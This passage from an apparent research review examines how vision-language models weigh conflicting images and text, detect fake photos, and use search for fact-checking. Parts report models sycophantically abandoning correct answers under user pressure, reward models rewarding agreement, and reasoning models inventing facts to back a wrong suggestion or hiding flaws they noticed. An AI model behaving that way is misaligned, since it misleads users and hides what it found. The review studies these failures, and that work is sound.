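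When asked what a picture showed, Qwen2.5-VL was right 92% of the time on Pascal VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs, but only 31% to 35% of the time on the two CIFAR collections, where it usually repeated the caption. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they may contain too little detail to outweigh a clear caption.

Later studies also found that the preferred source depends on the test. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-OneVision gave the text's answer to 55% of the conflicting questions and the image's answer to 33%, although it had favoured the image in Hua's test. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), all three models favoured text on one benchmark, but the two Qwen models favoured images on two others.

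Hua and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the models' internal activations whether picture and caption agreed. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in the last layers, so the activations there contained information about the conflict, although this doesn't show that the models used it.

The researchers also located attention heads that affect the choice. A head is one of the many small units that carry out attention, each moving information between words and image patches in its own way. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of single heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten and found three kinds:

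- An image head made the model report the picture more often, whatever the question. On Pascal VOC, accuracy on questions about the picture rose from 92% to 96%, but accuracy on questions about the caption fell from 86% to 55%.
- A caption head had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on captions to 96% and lowering accuracy on pictures to 74%.
- A "router" head favoured whichever source the question asked about. It raised accuracy on both, to 95% for pictures and 92% for captions.

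Pan and colleagues found similar heads by a different method. They ran a model on the picture alone and on the text alone, copied one head's output from each run into a run with both inputs, and measured how far the preferred answer moved. Ten examples were enough to identify the important heads. Making those heads attend more to either source steered answers towards that source. If adjusting a few heads can reverse the model's preference, much of that preference is a tendency to favour one source, since the model can evidently still read the other.

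### Users who insist and prompts that miscount

In both of those studies, the false text was a caption or other background material. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) had the user argue for the wrong answer instead. They selected 920 multiple-choice picture questions that all 11 of their models had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote user messages that insisted on a wrong option, using repetition, a false argument, a claim to expertise or emotional language. In one, it argued that a flying bird was perched because the picture showed no motion blur.

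After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The models differed widely:

| Model | Repetition | False argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 43% | 59% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 14% | 17% | 18% |

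Most of the arguments did not change GPT-4o's answers, but repetition alone did. Repetition adds no evidence, so sycophancy seems a better explanation than a response to evidence. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

A reminder to examine the picture carefully raised the average accuracy of the four commercial models by 4 to 9 points. But no message in the test argued for the right answer, so a model that ignored its users would have scored 100%. The gain could therefore come from better judgement or from paying less attention to the user.

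A prompt can also mislead a model by assuming something false without arguing for it. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to describe more objects than a picture contained, for example "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. They used only pictures in which the model had counted the objects correctly when asked directly.

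With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one. With more than four objects, they accepted the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time, even when it was far too high. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models were less confident of their own counts for larger groups. In two of the three models, lower confidence correlated with accepting the false number more often, but the correlation was weak in the third.

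Here too, a few attention heads had a large effect. The researchers disabled three to ten heads per model by replacing their outputs with an average. The models then accepted the false number in 1% to 10% of cases, down from 43% to 64% overall, and gave the true number in 71% to 78%. Their ordinary counting hardly changed. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision share a language model but process images differently, and half of their ten most influential heads were the same. This suggests that the tendency to copy the prompt comes largely from the language model.

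### How text can win with less weight

A model may follow the text because it gives text too much weight, or because the text supports its answer more clearly than the image does. Earlier studies could not separate these explanations. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured each one.

The researchers assembled 2,765 questions from DocVQA, VQAv2 and RealworldQA, each with a picture that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. The passage might describe a grey sky while the picture shows a blue one. They blurred the pictures at six levels, from none to severe, and replaced words in the passages with random ones at six levels, from no words to all of them. This gave 36 versions of each question, which they put to four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

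As expected, blurring the picture moved the models towards the text, and scrambling the text moved them towards the picture. Barua and colleagues propose that the models combine the two sources by a simple rule:

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

- s is the model's preference when it sees both sources. It is the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the picture's answer. A positive s favours the text, a negative s favours the picture, and 0 is a tie.
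- π_0 is the same measure when the model sees only the question. It shows which answer the model prefers before it has any evidence.
- e_T is the text's evidence: how far the text alone moves the preference away from π_0. It is usually positive.
- e_V is the picture's evidence, measured in the same way with the picture alone. It is usually negative, since the picture supports the other answer.
- β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives to text and picture when it sees both. A weight of 1 means that the evidence counts for as much in combination as it does alone.

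The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If the text and image are independent pieces of evidence about the answer, the odds after seeing both are the starting odds multiplied by one factor for the text and another for the image. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Barua and colleagues put a weight on the text term and another on the image term, both of which would be 1 for an observer that counted all the evidence in full. They let the weights vary because a model might systematically undercount one source.

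They estimated the two weights for each model and collection from questions where they had degraded at most one source, then used them to predict preferences on new questions where they had degraded both. R², roughly the share of the variation in preferences that the rule accounts for, was between 0.80 and 0.86 for three of the models and 0.69 for Gemma3.

A rule that the models simply follow whichever source makes them more confident predicted their preferences less well, with an R² 0.22 to 0.35 lower. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the strength of one source change the effect of the other barely improved the predictions. The weights also worked without refitting when the researchers blacked out parts of the picture and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them.

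When the pictures were clear and the passages intact, evidence from text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as evidence from pictures for every model and collection. This is partly due to the design, because the passages state the answers, while the model has to find them in the pictures.

Qwen3.5-4B shows how text can win even when a model gives it less weight. These are its averages on clean inputs:

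| Collection | Text: β_T × e_T | Picture: β_V × e_V | Text's pull relative to picture's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA | 0.542 × 4.36 = 2.36 | 0.820 × −3.03 = −2.48 | 0.95 |
| VQAv2 | 0.426 × 6.13 = 2.61 | 0.756 × −3.01 = −2.28 | 1.14 |
| RealworldQA | 0.477 × 4.77 = 2.27 | 0.707 × −1.65 = −1.17 | 1.94 |

On DocVQA, the model gave text about 0.66 times the weight it gave pictures, but the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the picture evidence. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.95, so the picture had slightly more influence than the text. On RealworldQA, the weight ratio was nearly the same (0.675), but the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so the text had almost twice as much influence as the picture (1.94).

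The model favored the image on DocVQA and the text on RealworldQA, although it gave images more weight than text on both. The main difference was that the image evidence was only about half as strong on RealworldQA, while the average text evidence hardly differed. From the final answers alone, an observer might conclude that the model trusted text more on RealworldQA.

The rule may also explain a result from Pan and colleagues. When Qwen3-VL was given only a picture, blurring it lowered accuracy from 85% to 65%. When false text accompanied the picture, blurring lowered the share of answers that matched the picture much further, from 47% to 3%. A blurred picture can still be enough to identify the right answer on its own, but too weak to outweigh a clear sentence that contradicts it.

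Barua and colleagues measured the probabilities of two fixed answers, but these don't always show what a model would say. When they let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, the choice agreed with the measured preference in 75% to 82% of the cases where swapping the answer labels made no difference. The rule also doesn't explain where the weights come from or predict how they differ between models. Gemma3 weighted the two sources about equally or slightly favoured text, while Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V favoured pictures.

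Newer commercial models also change their reliance on each source from task to task. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested how much less models rely on a source as it becomes harder to read. When the picture showed one written arithmetic problem and the text another, five of six small models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged picture. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six reacted more strongly to a damaged chart. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed both patterns, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested on the charts, showed the second.

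### Choosing a source without checking it

These experiments show which source determines a model's answer, but not whether the model checks if either source is true. In Barua's test, neither answer counts as correct. In the tests by Deng, Zhang and Rudman, the picture is right by design, so a model that always relied on the picture would err only when it misread one, but it would also accept every doctored photograph. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when the larger LLaVA judged claims more accurately without the accompanying pictures.

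Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether a model would notice the contradiction, express doubt or decline to answer, because their prompt told the models that the sources conflicted and required a single answer. Many false posts, such as the one with the Brisbane flood photograph, contain no such contradiction anyway.

Models often fail to mention that text and image conflict. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) found substantial weaknesses in models' ability to recognise contradictions between photographs and captions, though fine-tuning reduced these weaknesses. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed requests without asking them to look for flaws. Some requests contained text that contradicted the picture, while others had a missing or damaged picture, or a question too vague to answer.

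On average, the models pointed out a problem in 33.2% of cases. The Qwen3-VL models did so in 53% to 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40% and GPT-5.1 in 32%. The score covers only flawed requests, so it doesn't measure how often they would object to sound ones. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models often identified the flaw while reasoning but left it out of the answer.

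## Why might training leave models without a habit of checking?

Several causes are plausible. The best evidence concerns preference training, which rewards answers that people like and seems to make models more likely to go along with a false premise. The evidence for the other causes is weaker because most of it comes from studying finished models rather than from training the same model in two ways and comparing the results.

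Models may take inputs as real because they lack a checking mechanism, but this is still a hypothesis. Chen, Li and colleagues come close to stating it in *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification*. They call general models unreliable for detecting fake news "without systematic cross-verification mechanisms". But they blame errors in the models' reasoning, such as invented details and overconfidence about unverified claims, rather than trust in the input. Their proposed check therefore tests the model's explanations. A model that reasoned soundly from a doctored photograph could still reach a false conclusion.

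Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, give a different explanation for the tendency to answer "real". They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and used six image generators to make 1,200 fake counterparts. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B called every real photograph real but identified only 32% to 58% of the fakes. The 136 human participants identified 65% of the fakes but called 36% of the real photographs fake.

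The researchers conclude that the models call an image synthetic only when the evidence is unusually strong. If so, the models have a decision rule, but it is too strict for checking evidence. Training may have penalised them for calling real images synthetic, or given them too few images from new generators. The researchers tested neither explanation. Any such penalty also doesn't affect all models equally, since GLM-5.2 flagged every real image in VendorBench-100 as synthetic.

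### Training on descriptions

Developers train models to interpret pictures largely with captions and question-answer pairs. The correct response in these examples describes what the picture shows, so the model gets little practice at checking whether the scene ever happened.

The explanations in the legal-evidence test fit this account. When GPT-5.1 labeled an image real, 96% of its explanations relied on stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of artifacts, instead of naming a specific feature of the image. The figure was 79% for Qwen, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people. One generated picture showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food that way, but all four models confidently labeled it real. Such explanations are weak evidence, but they suggest that the models described how the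 picture looked without considering whether the scene made sense.

Models don't always report what a picture shows, so they have not learned only to describe. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested 11 open models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted only cases where the model gave the expected answer when it had no picture. With the picture, the models gave the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases on the main test set, and mostly gave the expected answer in the rest. Blurring the picture or adding noise made the expected answer more likely. The picture's clarity also affected the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

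Models therefore do sometimes reject what a picture shows, but this is different from checking whether it is true. A model that rejects a picture because it is unexpected could reject a genuine photograph of a rare event as easily as a fake.

A habit of doubt might not be enough. *CaughtCheating* (2025), a benchmark, asks models whether anything in a picture contradicts someone's claim. In one example, a man says he is alone, but a spoon in his food photograph reflects a girl with long hair. The paper reports that models perform poorly on such pictures, even though the question invites suspicion. They apparently fail to see or interpret the clue.

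### Rewards for agreement

In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores agreement with the user too highly, the main model learns to be sycophantic.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found this flaw in all five reward models it tested. Each test took a question on which the reward model had preferred the correct answer and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. The reward model then switched to the wrong answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small text model, switched in at least 55% of cases on every set, while Skywork-Qwen-8B switched in 20% to 37%.

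*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, tested models on maths problems that contradict themselves. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, went along with 36.03% of the problems instead of pointing out the contradiction. When the researchers excluded problems beyond the model's competence, the figure rose to 70.24%, so a lack of mathematical skill is a poor explanation.

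The same paper reports that SimPO, a preference-training method, increased these failures. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between finished models, because it comes from changing the training itself. Steering vectors, which push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it runs, reduced the failures. But trying to solve an impossible maths problem is very different from accepting a false photograph. The user who poses such a problem gives no opinion about the answer, and a model trained on many solvable exercises might treat every problem as solvable.

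Reasoning before answering helps some models resist a wrong suggestion. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, put questions with known answers to six older models, then repeated them with a wrong answer suggested by the user or attributed to a Stanford professor. These are the rates at which four of the models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one, first when they answered directly and then when they reasoned step by step:

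| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the suggested answer more often when it reasoned. Some models also produced false calculations or made-up facts to support the suggestion, so reasoning can make the remaining errors harder to notice. All six models were more likely to adopt the suggestion when their original answer was wrong, which suggests they were easier to sway when unsure.

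Sycophancy can't fully explain why models lean towards answering "real". *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as separate from truth bias, and all four models in the legal-evidence test leaned towards "real" even though the question contained no opinion for them to agree with.

Unwanted agreement may also have sources other than preference training. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) traces part of the bias toward answering "yes" to the attention models give to the system input, the part of the prompt that usually holds standing instructions. Shifting this attention to the image and the question substantially reduced the bias.

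*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found that models gave in to users more readily about a picture than about a written description containing the answer. A general tendency to agree would not explain that difference. The researchers attribute it to shorter training on images and the lower confidence that results. Deng and colleagues give a similar explanation for models' preference for text.

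### Questions with a false premise

A user can also build a mistake into a question without arguing for it. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with ten questions about each of 1,080 pictures. The first three questions described an object in the picture correctly, and the other seven repeated an error about its identity, one of its properties or its location. For example, a user might call a train "the bus on the tracks". GPT-5.4 answered that it appeared to be at a station platform, while Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that the vehicle was a train.

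On average, the models corrected 56% of the errors about an object's identity, 41% of those about its properties and 15% of those about its location. Across all three types, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 59% and GPT-5.4 corrected 29%. With repetition, the correction rates of ten of the 20 models fell by 5 to 16 percentage points between the first false question and the last question.

The models wrongly objected to only about 1% of the correct descriptions. Treating a false premise as the signal and a correction as a hit, the pooled rates of about 37% and 1% give a d′ of roughly 2.0 and a c of +1.3. These figures are rough because they pool 20 different models, but they imply that the models could often tell false premises from correct descriptions and seldom objected.

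A model's failure to correct a false premise doesn't show that it accepted the premise. If a user asks whether "the bicycle on the right" has drop handlebars and the picture shows only one bicycle, a helpful person might ignore the mistake about its position. Ma and colleagues therefore call such answers cooperation and don't count them as errors. How often models correct a mistake also depends on how it is worded. In a follow-up with 30 pictures and different false descriptions, three models corrected 59% of location errors.

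In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) also found that models struggle to recognise false premises about pictures, and that training designed to teach this skill improved their performance significantly. This suggests that the right examples can teach the skill, but it doesn't show that a lack of such examples caused the weakness.

A question can also refer to a picture that isn't there. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the pictures from 1,116 science questions and gave the questions to 28 models. Average accuracy fell by 14.5 points, but the models seldom declined to answer on the grounds that visual evidence was missing. According to the study, this doesn't prove the models imagined a picture, because the prompt requested an answer and the text still contained clues.

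### Missing facts and missing labels

A model without access to search has no information about events after its training data ended. This explains why it makes mistakes about recent events, but not why it would tend to accept content as true. ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, and the models Zhang and Stadie tested rejected many genuine news passages from 2026. In these cases, the missing information seems to have made the models too likely to reject true content.

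A model also receives no reliable sign of where a picture came from. It turns photographs and generated images into vectors in the same way, without labeling which is which. Models do use such a sign when one is visible, as the chatbots in NewsGuard's test did with the Sora logo.

Vankadaru and DuTell traced how evidence from a picture moves through models. They ran a model on a colour picture, then replaced its activations in one group of layers with those from a grayscale copy. If this had the same effect on the answer as showing the model the grayscale picture, the evidence must have been in that part of the network. In all 11 models, between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, the evidence moved from the positions that hold the picture to the position that produces the answer.

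Vankadaru and DuTell compared nine models and found that the evidence moved at nearly the same depth whether the picture contradicted the model's expectation or agreed with it. They found no sign of a separate route for surprising pictures. This is the closest thing here to direct evidence that a checking mechanism is missing, but the models were asked only to complete a statement about the picture. The study would not have detected a check that operates only when a user asks whether an image is genuine.

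### Encoders trained for meaning

Training an image encoder to match pictures with captions does little to teach it to detect forensic traces. A photograph of a flooded street and a convincing fake could have the same caption, so the encoder can match both correctly without detecting the differences between them.

Some models also shrink a picture before the encoder receives it. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested use images 224 or 336 pixels wide. Blur or noise added to the full-size picture had almost no effect on these models' answers, because shrinking removed most of it, but the same kind of damage had a clear effect when added after shrinking. Shrinking also destroys many forensic traces, so these encoders may never receive them.

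Encoders trained on captions can still retain information that helps distinguish real images from generated ones. Researchers have tested this by training a small classifier on the vectors from CLIP, a widely used encoder of this type, without changing CLIP itself. In their review of earlier work, Tan and colleagues describe a CLIP-based detector that needed only a few training examples and worked across a wide range of image generators.

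UnivFD, another detector that uses frozen CLIP vectors, caught none of the 1,200 fakes in one test. The vectors may still have contained traces of forgery. UnivFD may have learned the traces of older generators, or it may have scored the fakes higher than the real photographs but below the cut-off of 0.5. The failure was not unique to CLIP, since two other specialised detectors caught only 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes.

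### Is the information there but unused?

A model may hold information about whether an image is fake that its verdict doesn't reveal. Tan and colleagues looked for such information by combining each verdict with the model's stated confidence into a single score for how synthetic an image looked. This score had a ROC-AUC of 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Qwen, compared with 69% for people. They conclude that the models have more useful information than their confidence ratings suggest.

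That seems true mainly of GPT-5.1. Its verdicts alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 66%, so its confidence ratings added nine points. Confidence ratings added only one or two points for the Gemini models, and they lowered Qwen's ROC-AUC by five points.

Researchers can look for unused information more directly with probes, the small classifiers that Hua and colleagues trained on models' internal activations. If a probe correctly labels new examples, the activations contain information that predicts the labels.

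Cekinel, Karagoz and Çöltekin (2024) used this method on three small models in *Multimodal Fact-Checking with Vision Language Models*. They averaged the vectors from each model's last layer and trained a small neural network, the probe, to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In one arrangement, the model processed text and picture together; in the other, the probe combined separate vectors for each.

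They used two collections, Mocheg and Factify2. Mocheg contains claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. Factify2 takes its true claims from news agencies' tweets and its false ones from fact-checking sites. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the models' direct answers and for the best probe of each kind. Guessing would score about 33.

| Model and collection | Direct answer | Probe, joint vectors | Probe, separate vectors |
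| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL, Mocheg | 27.5 | 48.7 | 51.4 |
| Idefics2, Mocheg | 51.7 | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| PaliGemma, Mocheg | 33.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-VL, Factify2 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Idefics2, Factify2 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 67.0 |
| PaliGemma, Factify2 | 15.8 | 49.5 | 59.0 |

Separate vectors did better than joint ones in five of the six comparisons. Some of the separate vectors came from the multimodal model's underlying language model and image encoder, but others came from running the multimodal model on the text and the picture separately. The result suggests that combining the two inputs in these joint vectors loses useful information, not that separate encoders are always better. Separate vectors also had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried four arrangements with them and only two with joint vectors.

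The probe results only modestly support the idea that models contain information that they don't use in their answers. On Mocheg, Qwen-VL's probes scored much higher than its direct answers, but Idefics2's did not. PaliGemma's direct scores were low largely because it kept replying that it was not trained to answer such questions.

The best Factify2 probe probably learned to recognise where claims came from. It had an F1 of 98.2 on refuted claims, although it was given only the claim and its picture, without evidence. The same setup reached 57.8 on Mocheg, where all the claims came from fact-checking sites. Cekinel and colleagues suggest that differences between Factify2's sources made its false claims easier to recognise. A probe can score well by distinguishing a news agency's style from a rumour's, even if the vectors contain no information about truth. Salamon and colleagues cite a similar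 warning that general models may detect fake faces through visual shortcuts in the test images.

Even when a probe detects the right information in a model, the model may not use it in its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes. *One Bias After Another* used a probe to find a direction in reward models' vectors that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, and then removed it. This changed the answers but did not always reduce sycophancy. On one question set, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer fell from 36.5% to 16%. On another, the rate for a different model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

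Vankadaru and DuTell ran the same kind of test on evidence from pictures. In each model, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the answer the picture supported and replaced those heads' output with an average. In seven of the eight types of model they tested, this reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture. Disabling random heads reversed fewer, so the models were using the information in these heads.

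Strengthening the same heads' output corrected only 12% to 33% of the answers in which the model had followed its expectations instead of the picture. On a second set of pictures, it also reversed too many answers that had correctly followed the picture. These heads carry information about what a picture shows, even when the picture is a good forgery, so strengthening them could make a model more likely to believe a fake.

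## How much does searching for evidence help?

Searching for evidence helps capable models a lot, mainly because it lets them confirm true posts that they would otherwise call fake. In the most detailed experiment, searching roughly doubled GPT-4o's ability to tell real posts from fake ones but did almost nothing for a small model. It also made GPT-4o miss more fakes, partly because a search can confirm that a caption is true even when the picture comes from somewhere else. Pages containing false information can also mislead a model. The controlled experiments with pictures mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, while most tests of 2026 chatbots used only text.

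### From query to verdict

To check a post against outside evidence, a system has to turn the post into a query, fetch pages or pictures, discard the irrelevant ones and compare the claim with the rest. *Multimodal Climate Disinformation Detection* (2026) adds two main kinds of search to GPT-4o. A reverse image search traces a picture's source, and a text search looks for pages that support or contradict the claim.

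Searching for a video's caption and searching for its footage can lead to opposite conclusions. For the old video passed off as flooding in Lipa, a search for the caption would find reports of real floods there, and only a search for the footage could show that the video was old.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2024), in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection using Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a system called LVLM4FV that filters its evidence in two rounds. It starts with a written claim and a large collection of articles and pictures. A small, fast model turns the claim and every sentence in the collection into vectors, and the system keeps the sentences whose vectors are most similar to the claim's. A second small model does the same for pictures. Larger models then look at each remaining item and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is relevant. In one version, the system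 ranks the items by this score:

p = p(Yes) if the answer is "Yes"

p = λ × [1 − p(No)] if the answer is "No"

Here p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities the model gave those words, and λ is a small number that keeps irrelevant items at the bottom. For example, if λ is 0.01, a "Yes" with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, and a "No" with probability 0.6 scores 0.004.

Finally, a model compares the claim with each of the best items separately and judges whether the item supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. The majority answer becomes the verdict. Tahmasebi and colleagues report that LVLM4FV found better evidence and gave better verdicts than a system trained for the task. Voting could fail badly on the open web, though, because ten sites that copy one false report would outvote a single correct one.

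*Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that runs all of these kinds of search. A model first writes one question about the claim and its picture. A keyword search finds up to 1,000 passages, and comparing vectors narrows them to five. Two image searches, one using only the picture and the other using the picture, claim and question together, return three pictures each. The model uses each retrieved picture to answer the question or discards it as irrelevant. It then reaches a verdict from at most ten pieces of evidence.

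With Gemini 3 Pro as the model, this took about six minutes per claim and gave the right label 90.1% of the time. The score fell to 44.7% when a correct label counted only if its evidence was close enough to what human annotators had collected. Some of the rejected evidence may have been sound but missing from the annotators' lists. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that problem in another collection and relabelled part of it. But many of the correct labels may not have depended on the evidence. About 95% of the claims in the training data are false, so a system that always answered "refuted" would probably get about as many labels right as Gemini did.

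### The same posts with and without search

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *XFACTA*, tested how much search helps by giving models the same posts with and without it. They used 2,400 posts from X, half real and half fake, dated from January 2024 to April 2025. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorised the events. The real posts come from CNN, Fox News, *The Guardian* and the BBC. The fakes are posts that BBC-certified journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged as false. The researchers matched the two groups by topic and by the general look of their pictures.

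They tried eight kinds of search on a sample of 120 real and 120 fake posts, leaving out pages from the sites they had used to build the collection. These are GPT-4o's results without evidence and with six of the eight, with d′ and c (positive for a lean towards "real") calculated from the published rates:

| Evidence | Real posts called real | Fake posts called fake | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
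| None | 50.8% | 90.8% | 1.35 | −0.65 |
| Text found with the caption | 97.5% | 76.7% | 2.69 | +0.62 |
| Images found with the caption | 75.8% | 87.5% | 1.85 | −0.22 |
| Text found with the picture | 70.0% | 85.8% | 1.60 | −0.27 |
| Text found with questions a model wrote | 80.0% | 75.0% | 1.52 | +0.08 |
| Images found with questions a model wrote | 51.7% | 86.7% | 1.15 | −0.53 |
| News found with the caption (DuckDuckGo) | 80.0% | 88.3% | 2.03 | −0.18 |

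In the first two rows, the measured effect of evidence depends greatly on the choice of measure. Without evidence, GPT-4o flagged 90.8% of the fakes and 49.2% of the real posts. Since z(0.908) is 1.33 and z(0.492) is −0.02, d′ is 1.33 + 0.02 = 1.35, and c is −(1.33 − 0.02)/2, or about −0.65. With text found by searching for the caption, it flagged 76.7% of the fakes and 2.5% of the real posts. The z values are 0.73 and −1.96, so d′ is 2.69 and c is about +0.62.

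Search roughly doubled GPT-4o's ability to separate real posts from fakes, but it also turned a strong lean towards "fake" into an almost equally strong lean towards "real". Without search, GPT-4o caught many of the fakes only because it called 70% of all posts fake, so measuring only the share of fakes caught would make it look as if search had made the model worse.

The change would matter even more in an ordinary feed, where fakes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 posts were fake, then at these rates GPT-4o would flag about 45 fakes and 467 real posts without search, and about 38 fakes and 24 real posts with search.

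The 97.5% is probably too high for real posts in general. Large news organisations wrote all of the real posts, and other outlets usually cover the same events, so a search can easily confirm them. A true post from the only witness to an accident would be much harder to confirm. The searches also presumably took place after most of the fakes had been debunked, when more evidence was available than on the day they were posted.

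Smaller or weaker models gained less. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 71.7% to 81.3% accuracy with the same caption search, entirely because it accepted more real posts. Qwen-VL-7B fell from 60.8% to 59.7%. Without evidence, it already tended to answer "real", accepting 76.7% of the real posts and catching 44.4% of the fakes. With evidence, it did so more often, accepting 82.7% of the real posts and catching 38.1% of the fakes. Its d′ stayed at about 0.6, so it apparently could not use the pages that helped GPT-4o a lot.

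In Xiao and colleagues' results, searching for evidence lowered accuracy in six of the 24 combinations of model and search, five of them with Qwen. This contradicts their claim that every type of evidence consistently improves accuracy. They also say that evidence makes verdicts more balanced, but caption search widened the gap between Gemini's accuracy on real posts and on fakes from 13 points to 34.

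### Matching the search to the falsehood

Xiao and colleagues blame out-of-context images for the fakes that GPT-4o missed after a caption search. The event in the caption really happened, the search confirms it, and the model forgets its doubts about the picture. The results by type of fake partly support this:

| Evidence given to GPT-4o | Generated or altered images caught | Out-of-context images caught | False text caught |
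| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.7% | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Text found with the caption | 79.3% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Text found with the picture | 100% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| Text found with questions a model wrote | 86.2% | 60.4% | 82.1% |

With the caption search, GPT-4o caught fewer fakes of all three types. The drop was largest for out-of-context images, at nearly 17 points, but it was also 10 or 11 points for the other two types. A search that confirmed the caption would not explain why GPT-4o missed more posts with false text. The model seems to have become less likely to call any post fake without a definite reason. The groups are also small. The percentages are consistent with 29 generated or altered images, 48 out-of-context images and 56 posts with false text, with some posts in more than one group.

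Searching with the picture did better on generated and out-of-context images because it finds pages that contain the picture itself, often with text explaining what the picture shows. Using the caption to search for similar images was less useful. Two floods can look alike, for example, so a similar picture can't show that a photograph is from a different flood than the one named in its caption.

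Letting a model write its own search questions worked badly. Most of the questions paraphrased the caption, and others asked about details unrelated to why the post was false. The irrelevant evidence made GPT-4o less accurate but more confident on out-of-context images. It caught only 60.4% of the fakes, while its average stated confidence rose from 77 to 89 out of 100.

Xiao and colleagues combined the caption search with the picture search and removed pages from untrustworthy sites. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o then judged 88.3% of the 240 posts correctly, compared with 87.1% for the caption search alone. A different reasoning prompt raised this to 91.3%. With that prompt, GPT-4o caught more of the fakes (90.8%, up from 78.3%) but accepted fewer of the real posts (91.7%, down from 98.3%). Its d′ did not rise (about 2.9 before and 2.7 after), so the new prompt mainly reduced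 its bias towards accepting posts as real.

On the other 2,160 posts, the finished system beat all of the existing ones that Xiao and colleagues tried:

| System | Real posts called real | Fake posts called fake | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mocheg (trained detector) | 57.6% | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| SENs (trained detector) | 58.4% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| Sniffer (fine-tuned general model) | 71.0% | 41.1% | 56.1% |
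| HAMMER (trained detector) | 78.2% | 36.1% | 57.2% |
| MMFakeBench's method with GPT-4o | 61.5% | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| LEMMA (search system) with GPT-4o | 63.9% | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| XFacta's system with GPT-4o | 87.2% | 90.4% | 88.8% |

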